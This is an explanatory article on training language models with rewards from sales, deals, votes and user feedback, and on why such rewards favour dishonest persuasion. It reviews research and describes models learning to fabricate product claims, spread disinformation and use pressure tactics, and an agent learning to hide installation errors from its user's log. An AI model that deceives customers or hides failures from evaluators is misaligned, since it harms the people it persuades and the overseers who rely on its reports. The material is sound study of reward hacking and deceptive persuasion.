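# Training AI models on deals, agreement and user satisfaction: what the reward selects for

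## Social outcomes as training signals

Some language models learn from how people respond to them. The response may be a purchase, a signed deal, a vote, a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day. These are social outcome signals, which measure what another person or AI agent did after reading the model's words. Computers can count them easily, but it is much harder to measure whether the model told the truth or whether the other person ended up better off.

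For example, a customer asks a shop's AI sales assistant for headphones for a noisy train commute and buys the pair it recommends. The training system records a 1 for the sale, and would have recorded a 0 if the customer had left without buying. Nobody checks whether the headphones keep out train noise, so the system records a 1 even if the assistant promised that they would and they don't.

Real systems come close to this. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent from Tannenbaum's employer. Its developers built 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in real commercial conversations. In each pair, the message they marked as better came just before a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came just before the customer stalled or left. They also added 34,000 examples of constraints, such as making no claims absent from the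 shop's catalogue. These examples gave some attention to honesty, but the pairs contain no information about whether the purchase was a good one.

### How a score changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible reply. Reinforcement learning uses scores to change those probabilities. The training program gives the model a prompt, such as a customer's question and a product sheet, and the model writes several replies, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Something then scores each reply. The program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this many times with new prompts. Reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in how they turn scores into adjustments.

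Rejection fine-tuning is the simplest method. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same Amazon product and let twenty simulated customers choose between them. They discarded the pitch that lost the majority vote and trained the model to imitate the other.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also learns from low-scoring replies. It raises or lowers a reply's probability according to how far its score is above or below a second model's prediction. To limit each step, PPO stops adjusting a reply's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the desired direction (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

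Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does away with the second model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and each reply's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four pitches for the headphones win over 12, 9, 9 and 6 of 20 simulated customers. The scores are 0.60, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. The best pitch gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Training makes the best pitch more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged.

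When the score arrives only at the end, GRPO gives every word of the reply the same advantage. If a pitch that makes the sale contains four accurate sentences and one made-up claim, the claim is reinforced as much as the rest, even if it had nothing to do with the sale. Over many pitches such accidents should average out, leaving whatever persuades customers to buy, including any made-up claims that work.

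Developers usually add penalties to restrain what the model learns. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's ad-writing model with PPO to maximise a score minus two penalties. One penalty grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those it started with (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). The other grows with the length of the ad, and was added because the model had tended to write ads that were too long. The KL penalty limits how much the model changes, regardless of whether the changes make it more or less honest.

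### Where the score comes from

Developers can get the score from three places, and the choice affects what can go wrong.

Developers can use measured outcomes, which record what real people did. These outcomes are slow to collect and often sparse. Only 17.4 percent of the conversations in Javo's training data had a recorded outcome, and a developer who wants outcomes for a half-trained model's new replies has to put that model in front of paying customers.

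The audience can be simulated, with other language models playing the customers, voters or jurors. El and Zou gave each of their twenty customers a different persona and ran them all on one small OpenAI model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated juror that reports its probability of convicting, and rewarded the model playing the prosecutor for raising that probability. Simulated audiences respond immediately and without fatigue, but a simulated customer never uses the product and so can't find out later that it is disappointing. It has only the information in the prompt and the pitch, plus whatever the underlying model happens to have learned about the product.

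Developers can also train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the signal, and use its predictions as the score. Jiang and colleagues collected past Facebook ads that differed only in their text, marked the version with the higher click-through rate as better, and trained a reward model on these pairs. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) relied mainly on a reward model of annotators' preferences, but also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether a user would write again within ten minutes. Developers like reward models because they can score millions of replies without showing them to customers.

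The signals themselves vary in who produces them and how fast.

| Signal | Who emits it | How soon | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The buyer | Minutes to days, with refunds weeks later | The product suits the buyer |
| Deal | Both negotiating parties | When talks end | Both sides gain by agreeing |
| Price | Both parties, through the terms they accept | When talks end | Skill in bargaining for one side |
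| Belief change | A listener who reports a belief before and after | After each message, or at the end | The arguments were good |
| Group endorsement | The majority of a panel, electorate or simulated crowd | Once everyone has chosen | The message serves the group |
| Thumbs-up | The user | Seconds | The reply was helpful or accurate |
| Click | The reader of an ad or link | Seconds | Interest, and perhaps a purchase |
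| Retention | The user who keeps chatting or comes back | Minutes to weeks | The product is worth the user's time |

The last column lists what researchers hope each signal indicates. Nie and colleagues, for example, take a thumbs-up to indicate a "helpful or accurate response". But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can judge the reply's tone and confidence within seconds but can hardly judge its accuracy. Quick signals are convenient for training, but they often arrive before the person could know whether the reply was any good.

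### The signal gap and the prediction gap

A score can go wrong in two separate ways. The signal gap is the difference between what a signal measures and the quality it is supposed to represent: the customer bought the headphones, and the headphones are useless on a train. The prediction gap is the difference between what a reward model predicts and the signal it learned to predict: the reward model expected a sale, and the customer walked away. If we put all three quantities on one scale and write $\hat{r}$ for the prediction, $s$ for the signal and $q$ for the quality, then

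$$\hat{r} - q = (\hat{r} - s) + (s - q)$$

The first bracket is the prediction gap and the second is the signal gap. A perfect reward model reduces the prediction gap to zero but leaves the signal gap unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, 100 customers hear an honest pitch, of whom 30 buy and 27 are glad they did. Another 100 hear an inflated pitch, of whom 40 buy but only 22 are glad. A reward model that predicts purchases perfectly scores the pitches at 0.30 and 0.40, so training pushes the assistant towards inflated pitches. A less accurate reward model might have confused the two pitches and done less damage.

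The prediction gap is sometimes large. On new batches of comparisons from live chats, Nie and colleagues' reward models picked the annotators' preferred reply only 50 to 55 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Adding data from the new batch to the training set raised this to between 61 and 67 percent. The gap also tends to widen during training, because the model being trained shifts towards replies that the reward model overrates. On user conversations, the reward model rated the twelfth version of their chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The signal gap may also explain some of the shortfall, since the annotators were themselves a stand-in for users.

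One remedy is to drop the reward model and train on direct user feedback. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a video recommender, where direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610 percent and a learned reward model raised it by 0.537 percent. The report argues that direct feedback reflects users' real preferences and so leaves less room for the system to exploit a flawed score. Direct feedback does remove the gap between predicted and actual feedback, but watch time is still a proxy for what users want, and a recommender can exploit that difference without a reward model.

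Developers sometimes accept a wider signal gap on purpose. Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that the true goal of an ad is usually a purchase, but that they trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. The gap also widens when measurement ends before some outcomes occur. Tannenbaum's field trial subtracted refunds and cancellations from revenue, but stopped counting them 30 days after the trial closed on 30 September, so it would miss a refund for a holiday that went badly in December. With simulated audiences, any difference between the simulated customers and real ones is also part of the signal gap, because the simulated response is the signal.

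*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), distinguishes process harm, which is bypassing someone's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the resulting belief or choice is bad for that person. If an assistant lies to a customer about a pair of headphones and the customer loves them anyway, the customer has suffered only process harm. An honest pitch can still cause outcome harm if the buyer regrets the purchase. An outcome-only reward, which depends on the final result and ignores how the model reached it, doesn't measure either kind of harm.

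### Honest persuasion, and what counts against it

Honest persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through information and arguments that are true, relevant and not misleading. Akbulut and colleagues describe a similar idea, rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their goals and the other person is persuaded only if the evidence holds up when they examine it themselves.

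Three kinds of failure recur in the research. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and flattery is sycophancy in the form of praise. Fabrication is making a factual claim with no support in the information the model had, whether or not the model detects this. Pressure tactics push someone to decide without offering relevant reasons, for example through threats, insistence or falsely saying "this is my last offer".

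The definition of fabrication deliberately leaves out intent. Akbulut and colleagues reserve "deception" for intentionally causing false beliefs, and Wei and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which the model fails to recognise that its claim lacks support. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy but doesn't affect the reward, since a false claim that closes the sale earns the same score whether or not the model intended to deceive.

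Wei and colleagues also provide the most useful classification of persuasion tactics, with 31 aligned strategies and 11 misaligned ones. They divide the misaligned strategies into two groups. Distortive strategies corrupt the information: false information (including fabricated evidence), misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. Coercive strategies pressure the listener: threats, social punishment, discouragement, creating dependency, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules of the decision, and "belief coercion", which means dictating what the listener should conclude. Akbulut and colleagues define coercion more narrowly, as forcibly restricting someone's options, so merely telling a juror what to believe would not count.

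The map only partly fits the definitions above. Fabrication falls under the distortive strategies. Most pressure tactics are coercive, but Wei and colleagues class time pressure and supply scarcity as aligned, although they define time pressure as "pressuring someone to make a choice". This is defensible, because a real deadline is a relevant fact and an invented one would count as false information. The map barely captures sycophancy, because it classes both complimenting people and presenting information that confirms their existing beliefs as aligned. This count would therefore not flag a model that learned to win a conviction through flattery.

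The people whose reactions are used as training signals may also miss flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed privacy intrusions and overconfidence, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behavior. The study was small, but a user who doesn't notice a tactic is unlikely to mark it down.

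Vague puffery, such as "you'll never want to take these headphones off", is a borderline case. Nobody could check it, so it is hardly a factual claim and hence not a fabrication. It also gives the customer no reason to buy, so it isn't honest persuasion. It becomes fabrication once it is specific enough to be false, as in "the lowest price in the country". Researchers draw the line in different places. *IB-RL* (2026) uses a simulated telesales customer who loses the same 0.15 points of trust whether the agent resorts to vague pricing, a false "lowest price", exaggerated guarantees or manufactured urgency. An auditor who counts only unsupported factual claims would not count the vague pricing. Any figure for how much a model "deceives" therefore depends partly on whether vague claims count.

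The other case is withholding a reservation price, the worst price that a buyer or seller would still accept. Suppose a seller would take $80 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $120. They negotiate over how to split the $40 difference, called the surplus. A model selling the bicycle can honestly ask for $110 without revealing the $80. The buyer knows that sellers have a floor and don't announce it, so the silence creates no false belief, and the seller's goal is obvious. If the model says "I can't go below $105", it makes a false claim about its instructions and falsely presents that price as final, so the sentence is both a fabrication and a pressure tactic. Silence about a cracked frame would mislead the buyer, who would reasonably assume that the frame is sound. The crack affects whether the buyer gains anything from the deal, whereas the floor price affects only how the two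 sides divide the gain.

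## Why an outcome score cannot tell honest success from dishonest success

If the bicycle sells for $110, the training system records $110, whether the model mentioned the cracked frame or not. Training pushes the model towards silence only if silence sells more bicycles or gets a better price, so that pitches that leave out the crack score higher on average. Economists and machine learning researchers have studied when dishonesty has this advantage, mostly with mathematical models simple enough to solve on paper.

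### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose a model writes sixteen sales pitches for the headphones, and the training program keeps the highest-scoring one for the model to imitate. Suppose also the score is the sum of two parts. Merit, $M$, is the strength of the true reasons the pitch gives for buying. Tactic, $T$, is everything else that persuades the customer to buy, such as flattery or an invented deadline.

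$$S = M + T$$

Let merit and tactic vary independently from pitch to pitch, each with a normal distribution, and call their standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_T$. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Merit and tactic contribute to that excess in proportion to their variances, so the winning pitch beats the average pitch by

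$$\Delta M = 1.77\,\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_T^2}}, \qquad \Delta T = 1.77\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_T^2}}$$

If merit and tactic both have a standard deviation of 1, each rises by about 1.25. If tactic's standard deviation is 2 instead, merit rises by about 0.79 and tactic by about 3.16. In the second case, the customer hears somewhat better reasons and much more manipulation. A researcher who finds that training improved a model's arguments therefore can't tell from that whether it also made the model less honest.

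Things get worse when tactics lower merit. A pitch has limited room, and a sentence of invented urgency takes the place of a sentence about noise cancelling. Pitches strong on tactics then tend to be weak on merit. If the correlation between the two is $\rho$, the change in merit becomes

$$\Delta M = 1.77\,\frac{\sigma_M^2+\rho\,\sigma_M\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_T^2+2\rho\,\sigma_M\sigma_T}}$$

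which is negative once $\rho$ falls below $-\sigma_M/\sigma_T$. With equal spread this can't happen. With tactics varying twice as much as merit, a correlation of −0.5 wipes out the gain in merit, and at −0.7 merit falls by about 0.48 while tactic rises by about 3.10. The score still goes up by 2.62, so from the developer's side the training looks like a success.

Writing more drafts multiplies both changes by the same factor. (El and Zou kept the best of two, for which 1.77 becomes 0.56.) But the normal distribution is an optimistic assumption, because it leaves out rare, extremely effective tactics. If one pitch in a hundred contains a lie that almost always closes the sale, a batch of two pitches will include such a lie 2 percent of the time, a batch of sixteen 15 percent and a batch of two hundred 87 percent.

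None of this shows that tactics raise scores, but Wei and colleagues looked for evidence in their simulated trials. They analysed 8,800 exchanges with a juror who leaned towards acquittal to see which of their 42 strategies were associated with a higher final belief in guilt, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model playing the prosecutor. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations. Several honest strategies, including logical appeal, also had positive associations. These are correlations from a single simulated juror, but they suggest that both terms in $S = M + T$ contributed to the score.

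### Paying for one task among several

Economists have studied this problem in the workplace. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their answer is that a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

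Take a human shop assistant who can spend an hour closing sales or checking that products suit the customers. On a fixed wage she does some of each, since the model allows for people doing a certain amount of work without extra pay. Now the shop adds a commission $\alpha$ for each hour's worth of sales. If $t_1$ is the time she spends on closing, $t_2$ the time she spends on checking and $C$ the cost to her of the total, she chooses the two to maximise

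$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1+t_2)$$

An extra hour of work takes a salesperson the same effort whether she spends it closing sales or checking, but she earns commission only for closing. In this simplified model, if she is paid any commission, however small, she stops checking entirely. A shop that cares about returns and complaints may therefore do better to pay no commission, even though it measures sales perfectly.

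The analogy needs some care because a language model doesn't get tired or have only eight hours in a day. In training, the limited resources are the space in a reply and the probability that the model divides among different kinds of reply. The counterpart of a fixed wage is to leave sales out of the reward and rely on whatever honesty the model acquired earlier. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in Meta's ad training, is a compromise because it weakens the incentive to sell without removing it.

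Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies only where the unmeasured task detracts from the measured one. If customers buy more when the product description is accurate, a commission on sales also rewards accuracy, and $\rho$ in the selection example is positive.

### Persuasion without a false statement

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can benefit greatly from an audience that learns nothing useful, without saying anything false. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the facts. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result.

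If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor's best choice is a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she correctly takes a "guilty" result to mean a 50 percent chance of guilt. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

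The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening, so only the prosecutor benefits. Nobody deceived her, and every statement was true and relevant, so by most standards this is honest persuasion. But a training system that counted convictions would score the blunt investigation at 0.60 and the thorough one at 0.30.

Bayes's rule, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, limits how often the persuader can succeed. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if the audience starts with a belief $p$ and acts only once its belief reaches a higher threshold $t$, the persuader can succeed in at most a share $p/t$ of cases.

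The same rule limits what a model can earn from rewards based on belief change, such as the one Wei and colleagues used. If a juror applies Bayes's rule, starts from the true rate of guilt and knows how the prosecutor picks evidence, the juror's average belief over many cases cannot rise, so a model rewarded for raising it would earn nothing on average. Any average gain must come from jurors who started out wrong or who draw the wrong conclusion from what they hear. A model can honestly correct the first error or dishonestly exploit the second, and the reward combines the gains from both.

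### What changes when the persuader can lie

The prosecutor's result depends on his committing openly to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and on his being unable to distort or hide the finding afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that these conditions roughly hold in some settings. For example, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone.

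A sales chatbot has no such constraint, and neither did the models in a set of experiments built on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models as persuaders, and they describe the aim as influence through selective information without deception. But in their formal set-up, the persuader reads the true state of the world in its prompt before it writes, and its reward depends only on the listener's final stance. Training does give the persuader settled habits, which are a kind of commitment. But the listener never learns what those habits are, whereas the judge was protected by knowing exactly how the investigation worked.

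*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an intermediate case, in which the official report reaches the audience unaltered with some probability and the sender otherwise replaces it with any message he likes. With the numbers from the prosecutor example, the prosecutor can still win 60 convictions if the laboratory's own report gets through at least four times in seven, because he can order a more accurate test to make up for the judge's suspicion. Below that point, a report of guilt is such weak evidence that the judge acquits everyone. Distrust can even help the audience. In the paper's main example, a government wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy. When the bank becomes less independent, the government has to ask it for a more revealing report, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

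Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that, when the audience applies Bayes's rule and understands the persuader's incentives, no other way of communicating, including lying, gains the persuader more than commitment does. Lying therefore cannot raise the 60 percent against such an audience. It helps only when the audience is too trusting, as people often are. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, review several laboratory studies in which listeners put too much faith in messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody could check. Most researchers who train against a simulated audience, including Cheng and You, also keep the listener's parameters fixed while the persuader's change, so the listener cannot become warier as the persuader learns.

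### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the same weakness in people who rate an AI system's work. Their evaluators see only some of what the system did and fill in the rest from their own expectations. Write $J$ for the average quality of the system's work and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks on average to the evaluator. The two differ by the average overestimate, $\bar E^+$, and the average underestimate, $\bar E^-$:

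$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The last two terms together are the signal gap. Training on the evaluator's judgments maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose no behaviour both looks best and is best. The behaviour that looks best then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the behaviour that is best, so its signal gap must be larger. A larger gap requires either more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or less underestimation at a cost in real quality, which they call overjustification. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and it does not assume any intention to deceive.

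They illustrate both with an AI agent that installs software while its user reads a log. In the first example, the agent can redirect error messages away from the log. A user who finds no mention of a package can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If the user trusts the agent too much and thinks hiding is unlikely, a clean log looks better than one with an error, and training teaches the agent to suppress errors, which is inflation. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. An overly suspicious user assumes that the agent skipped the job, so training favours long, detailed logs that the user would rather not read, which is overjustification. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical in order to prevent inflation can therefore cause overjustification.

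Lang and colleagues tested whether a learning algorithm could correct for what the evaluator can't see if it was given an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. In three of four toy cases, it found the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the algorithm could not learn from any amount of feedback how the user would value each case. Real developers would also have to work out what the evaluator believes, which the algorithm was given in these tests.

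The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, because the overestimates and underestimates then cancel out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is in this position, but training tends to undermine it because the model's behaviour changes at every step while the audience's expectations stay the same.

### When the reward model is wrong as well

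Lang and colleagues assume unlimited feedback, which removes the prediction gap. Real reward models do make mistakes, and an influential early measurement of the consequences came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate its verdicts, and then optimised a language model against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. When they simply picked the best of $n$ replies, the large model's score followed the curve

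$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and further optimisation does harm. Larger reward models, and models trained on more data, did better.

The simple selection example has no such peak, because merit keeps rising along with tactic. Merit would fall only if the tactics reduced it, or if the reward model's errors grew as replies became less like its training data.

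In 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, trains on people's comparisons without a reward model, but Lang and colleagues show that their theorem applies to it too. Gao's experiment treated the large model's scores as the truth, so it could not detect a signal gap.

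### When the signal stays sound

The theory also implies that an outcome is a fair guide to honesty under certain conditions. The four most important each help less than one might expect.

Suppose that instead of running an investigation, the prosecutor commits to how often he will lie and then declares each defendant guilty or innocent, while a fact-checker flags some of the lies. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that he responds by lying more. With no fact-checker, he falsely accuses 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. If the fact-checker catches half of all lies, he falsely accuses 60 of them, the judge discards the 30 flagged accusations, and she convicts 60 people as before. With these numbers, the judge gains nothing until the fact-checker catches more than four in seven lies. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* finds a similar pattern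 when the sender already knows the truth. As detection improves, lying becomes more common at first and then less common.

Checking doesn't prevent omission either. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the sender cannot fake evidence but can run several tests in private and show only the most flattering result. The audience discounts the evidence because it doesn't know how many tests there were. Under fairly general conditions, the sender still does as well as the fully committed prosecutor, and does even better if the audience doesn't discount. Fréchette and colleagues' laboratory games with full commitment give some grounds for optimism. Listeners learned more when senders could withhold information but not misreport it, although the theory predicted no difference.

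Repeated dealings make lying risky, because a cheated customer may not come back. Arieli and Stewart cite research in which a sender's concern for reputation has roughly the same effect as commitment. But in these models, reputation secures the prosecutor's 60 percent, which is far from full candour. Reinforcement learning also usually scores each conversation separately, so the customer's later distrust doesn't affect the score unless developers keep measuring for long enough or ask for a verdict once the customer has seen the consequences.

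To be informed, an audience has to understand both the product and how the speaker chose what to say about it. The judge was safe from deception because she knew how the prosecutor chose what to show her. A customer who can tell good headphones from bad is still only partly informed if they don't realise that the assistant picked its words from thousands of tested variants.

Lying can also have a downside for the liar, and among humans it often does. In an experiment by the economist Samad, people did not lie more when a fact-checker was at work, contrary to the theory, and Samad reads this as a sign that they dislike lying. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, add another reason. Most people asked to persuade others told the truth even when they had an incentive to lie, because they wrongly believed that the truth would be more convincing. When they did not have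 to persuade anyone, most followed the incentive and lied. A model that learned from human writing may start out with similar habits. But an outcome-only reward does not penalize lying, so training would gradually remove those habits wherever lies worked better. Of the four conditions, a downside to lying is the easiest for developers to supply themselves, by adding a penalty to the reward.

### What experiments should find

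If this theory is right, training on outcomes should usually strengthen honest and dishonest tactics together. If an experiment strengthened only the honest ones, that would suggest that the audience was hard to fool, or that the model's dishonest replies rarely differed enough in effect for training to select them. More optimisation should also widen the gap between the score and an independent measure of quality, even if quality improves at first.

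Persuaders should be more dishonest when their audience is harder to persuade. A judge who must be at least 50 percent sure of guilt to convict, and who starts at 30 percent, will convict in at most 60 percent of cases if she reasons correctly. If she starts at 10 percent, the maximum is 20 percent, and a persuader who wants more convictions has to mislead her. Cheng and You's results fit the idea that doubtful listeners are harder to persuade, since their models generally gained more from listeners who began with medium or high confidence in the claim. Wei and colleagues' results fit the idea that resistance leads to more dishonesty, since their models fabricated more against a stubborn juror than against a neutral one. The prediction could reverse if an audience is hard to persuade because it ignores unsupported claims. To tell these cases apart, an experiment would have to vary the audience's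 starting belief and its gullibility separately.

The ceiling $p/t$ can serve as a test. Researchers who know the true rate of guilt, or the true share of products that suit the customer, can calculate how often, at most, a perfectly rational audience would say yes. A model that succeeds more often than that must be benefiting from the audience's mistakes, even if no auditor can identify the sentence that caused them.

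Finally, we should expect dishonesty to be concentrated in claims the evaluator can't check. A model negotiating over a product sheet that both sides can read should misstate the sheet less than it misstates things only it knows, such as its own reservation price. Weak fact-checking should mostly lead the persuader to try lying more often, with little change in how often the persuader succeeds.

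## Experiments that reward persuasion and sales before simulated audiences

In theory, training on outcomes strengthens whatever persuades the audience, honest or not. Researchers can test this cheaply by having one language model persuade another and comparing what the persuader wrote with the facts it was given. In the two main experiments that measured honesty, training reduced it, slightly in one and drastically in the other. Much of the difference is due to what the researchers counted and how much the simulated listeners trusted the persuader.

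### Shoppers, voters and social media users

El and Zou trained two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three writing tasks. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included instructions to be honest, such as an instruction in the sales task to stay true to the product description.

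The twenty simulated readers had personalities from short character sketches, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader saw two competing texts, wrote down some thoughts and picked a text. Readers acting as shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so a pitch couldn't put them off buying altogether. They saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the original description.

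El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the winning text. Their own method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each reader thought. If $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the competing texts, $t_i$ the thoughts of reader $i$ and $\pi$ the probability that the model assigns, training minimises

$$-\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

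The idea is that a vote rewards or discards a whole pitch, while a reader's thoughts may identify the sentence that worked. (More detailed signals can make persuasion training more effective. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), rewards based on the listener's beliefs during the conversation beat outcome-only training.)

OpenAI's GPT-4o measured harm by comparing each test output with its source and answering a yes-or-no question about the output. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged and each trained model's win rate, which is how often its texts beat the untrained model's. A win rate of 50 is a tie.

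| Percent | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** win rate | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
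| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media:** win rate | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while the share flagged for disinformation fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 percent with rejection fine-tuning and 5.53 percent with text feedback.

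The changes in wording could be small. For a Garmin watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the model trained with rejection fine-tuning used the phrase "high-quality materials". The model trained with text feedback described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died, while the article reported at least 78 deaths.

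### Checking the headline figures

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version trained with rejection fine-tuning gained 6.3 points in sales, and its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The version trained with text feedback had the 14.0 percent rise and gained 5.9 points in sales.

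The election figures come from two different models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points in vote share, but the rises reported alongside it, 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism, come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou's 2026 ICML abstract pairs the figures in the same way.

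El and Zou also report gains as percentage points above a tie but harms as relative increases. A rise from 50 to 56.3 percent of purchases is a relative increase of 12.5 percent, so Llama's sales under rejection fine-tuning grew faster in relative terms than its misrepresentation. For Llama's sales pitches, much of the disproportion that El and Zou describe between modest gains and increased harm therefore comes from the units.

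The sales figures also rest on very few flagged pitches. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 from the version trained with text feedback. A rough calculation that treats the pitches as independent puts both increases well within sampling error. Qwen's social media disinformation rose from 17 posts to 49, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance in the choice of articles.

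The best evidence for the smaller effects is therefore that so many of them moved in the same direction. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose again, and the average gains in sales and elections were larger than with the first audience, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased for both models and both training methods with both audiences, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement did not rise in every case.

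### Did the misleading pitches make the sales?

GPT-4o flagged as misleading 2.60 percent of the pitches by Llama trained with text feedback. Even if each of these had won over every customer instead of half of them, they would have added only 1.3 points to the model's win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches, the gain must have come mainly from something else, such as clearer descriptions, a warmer tone or vague puffery.

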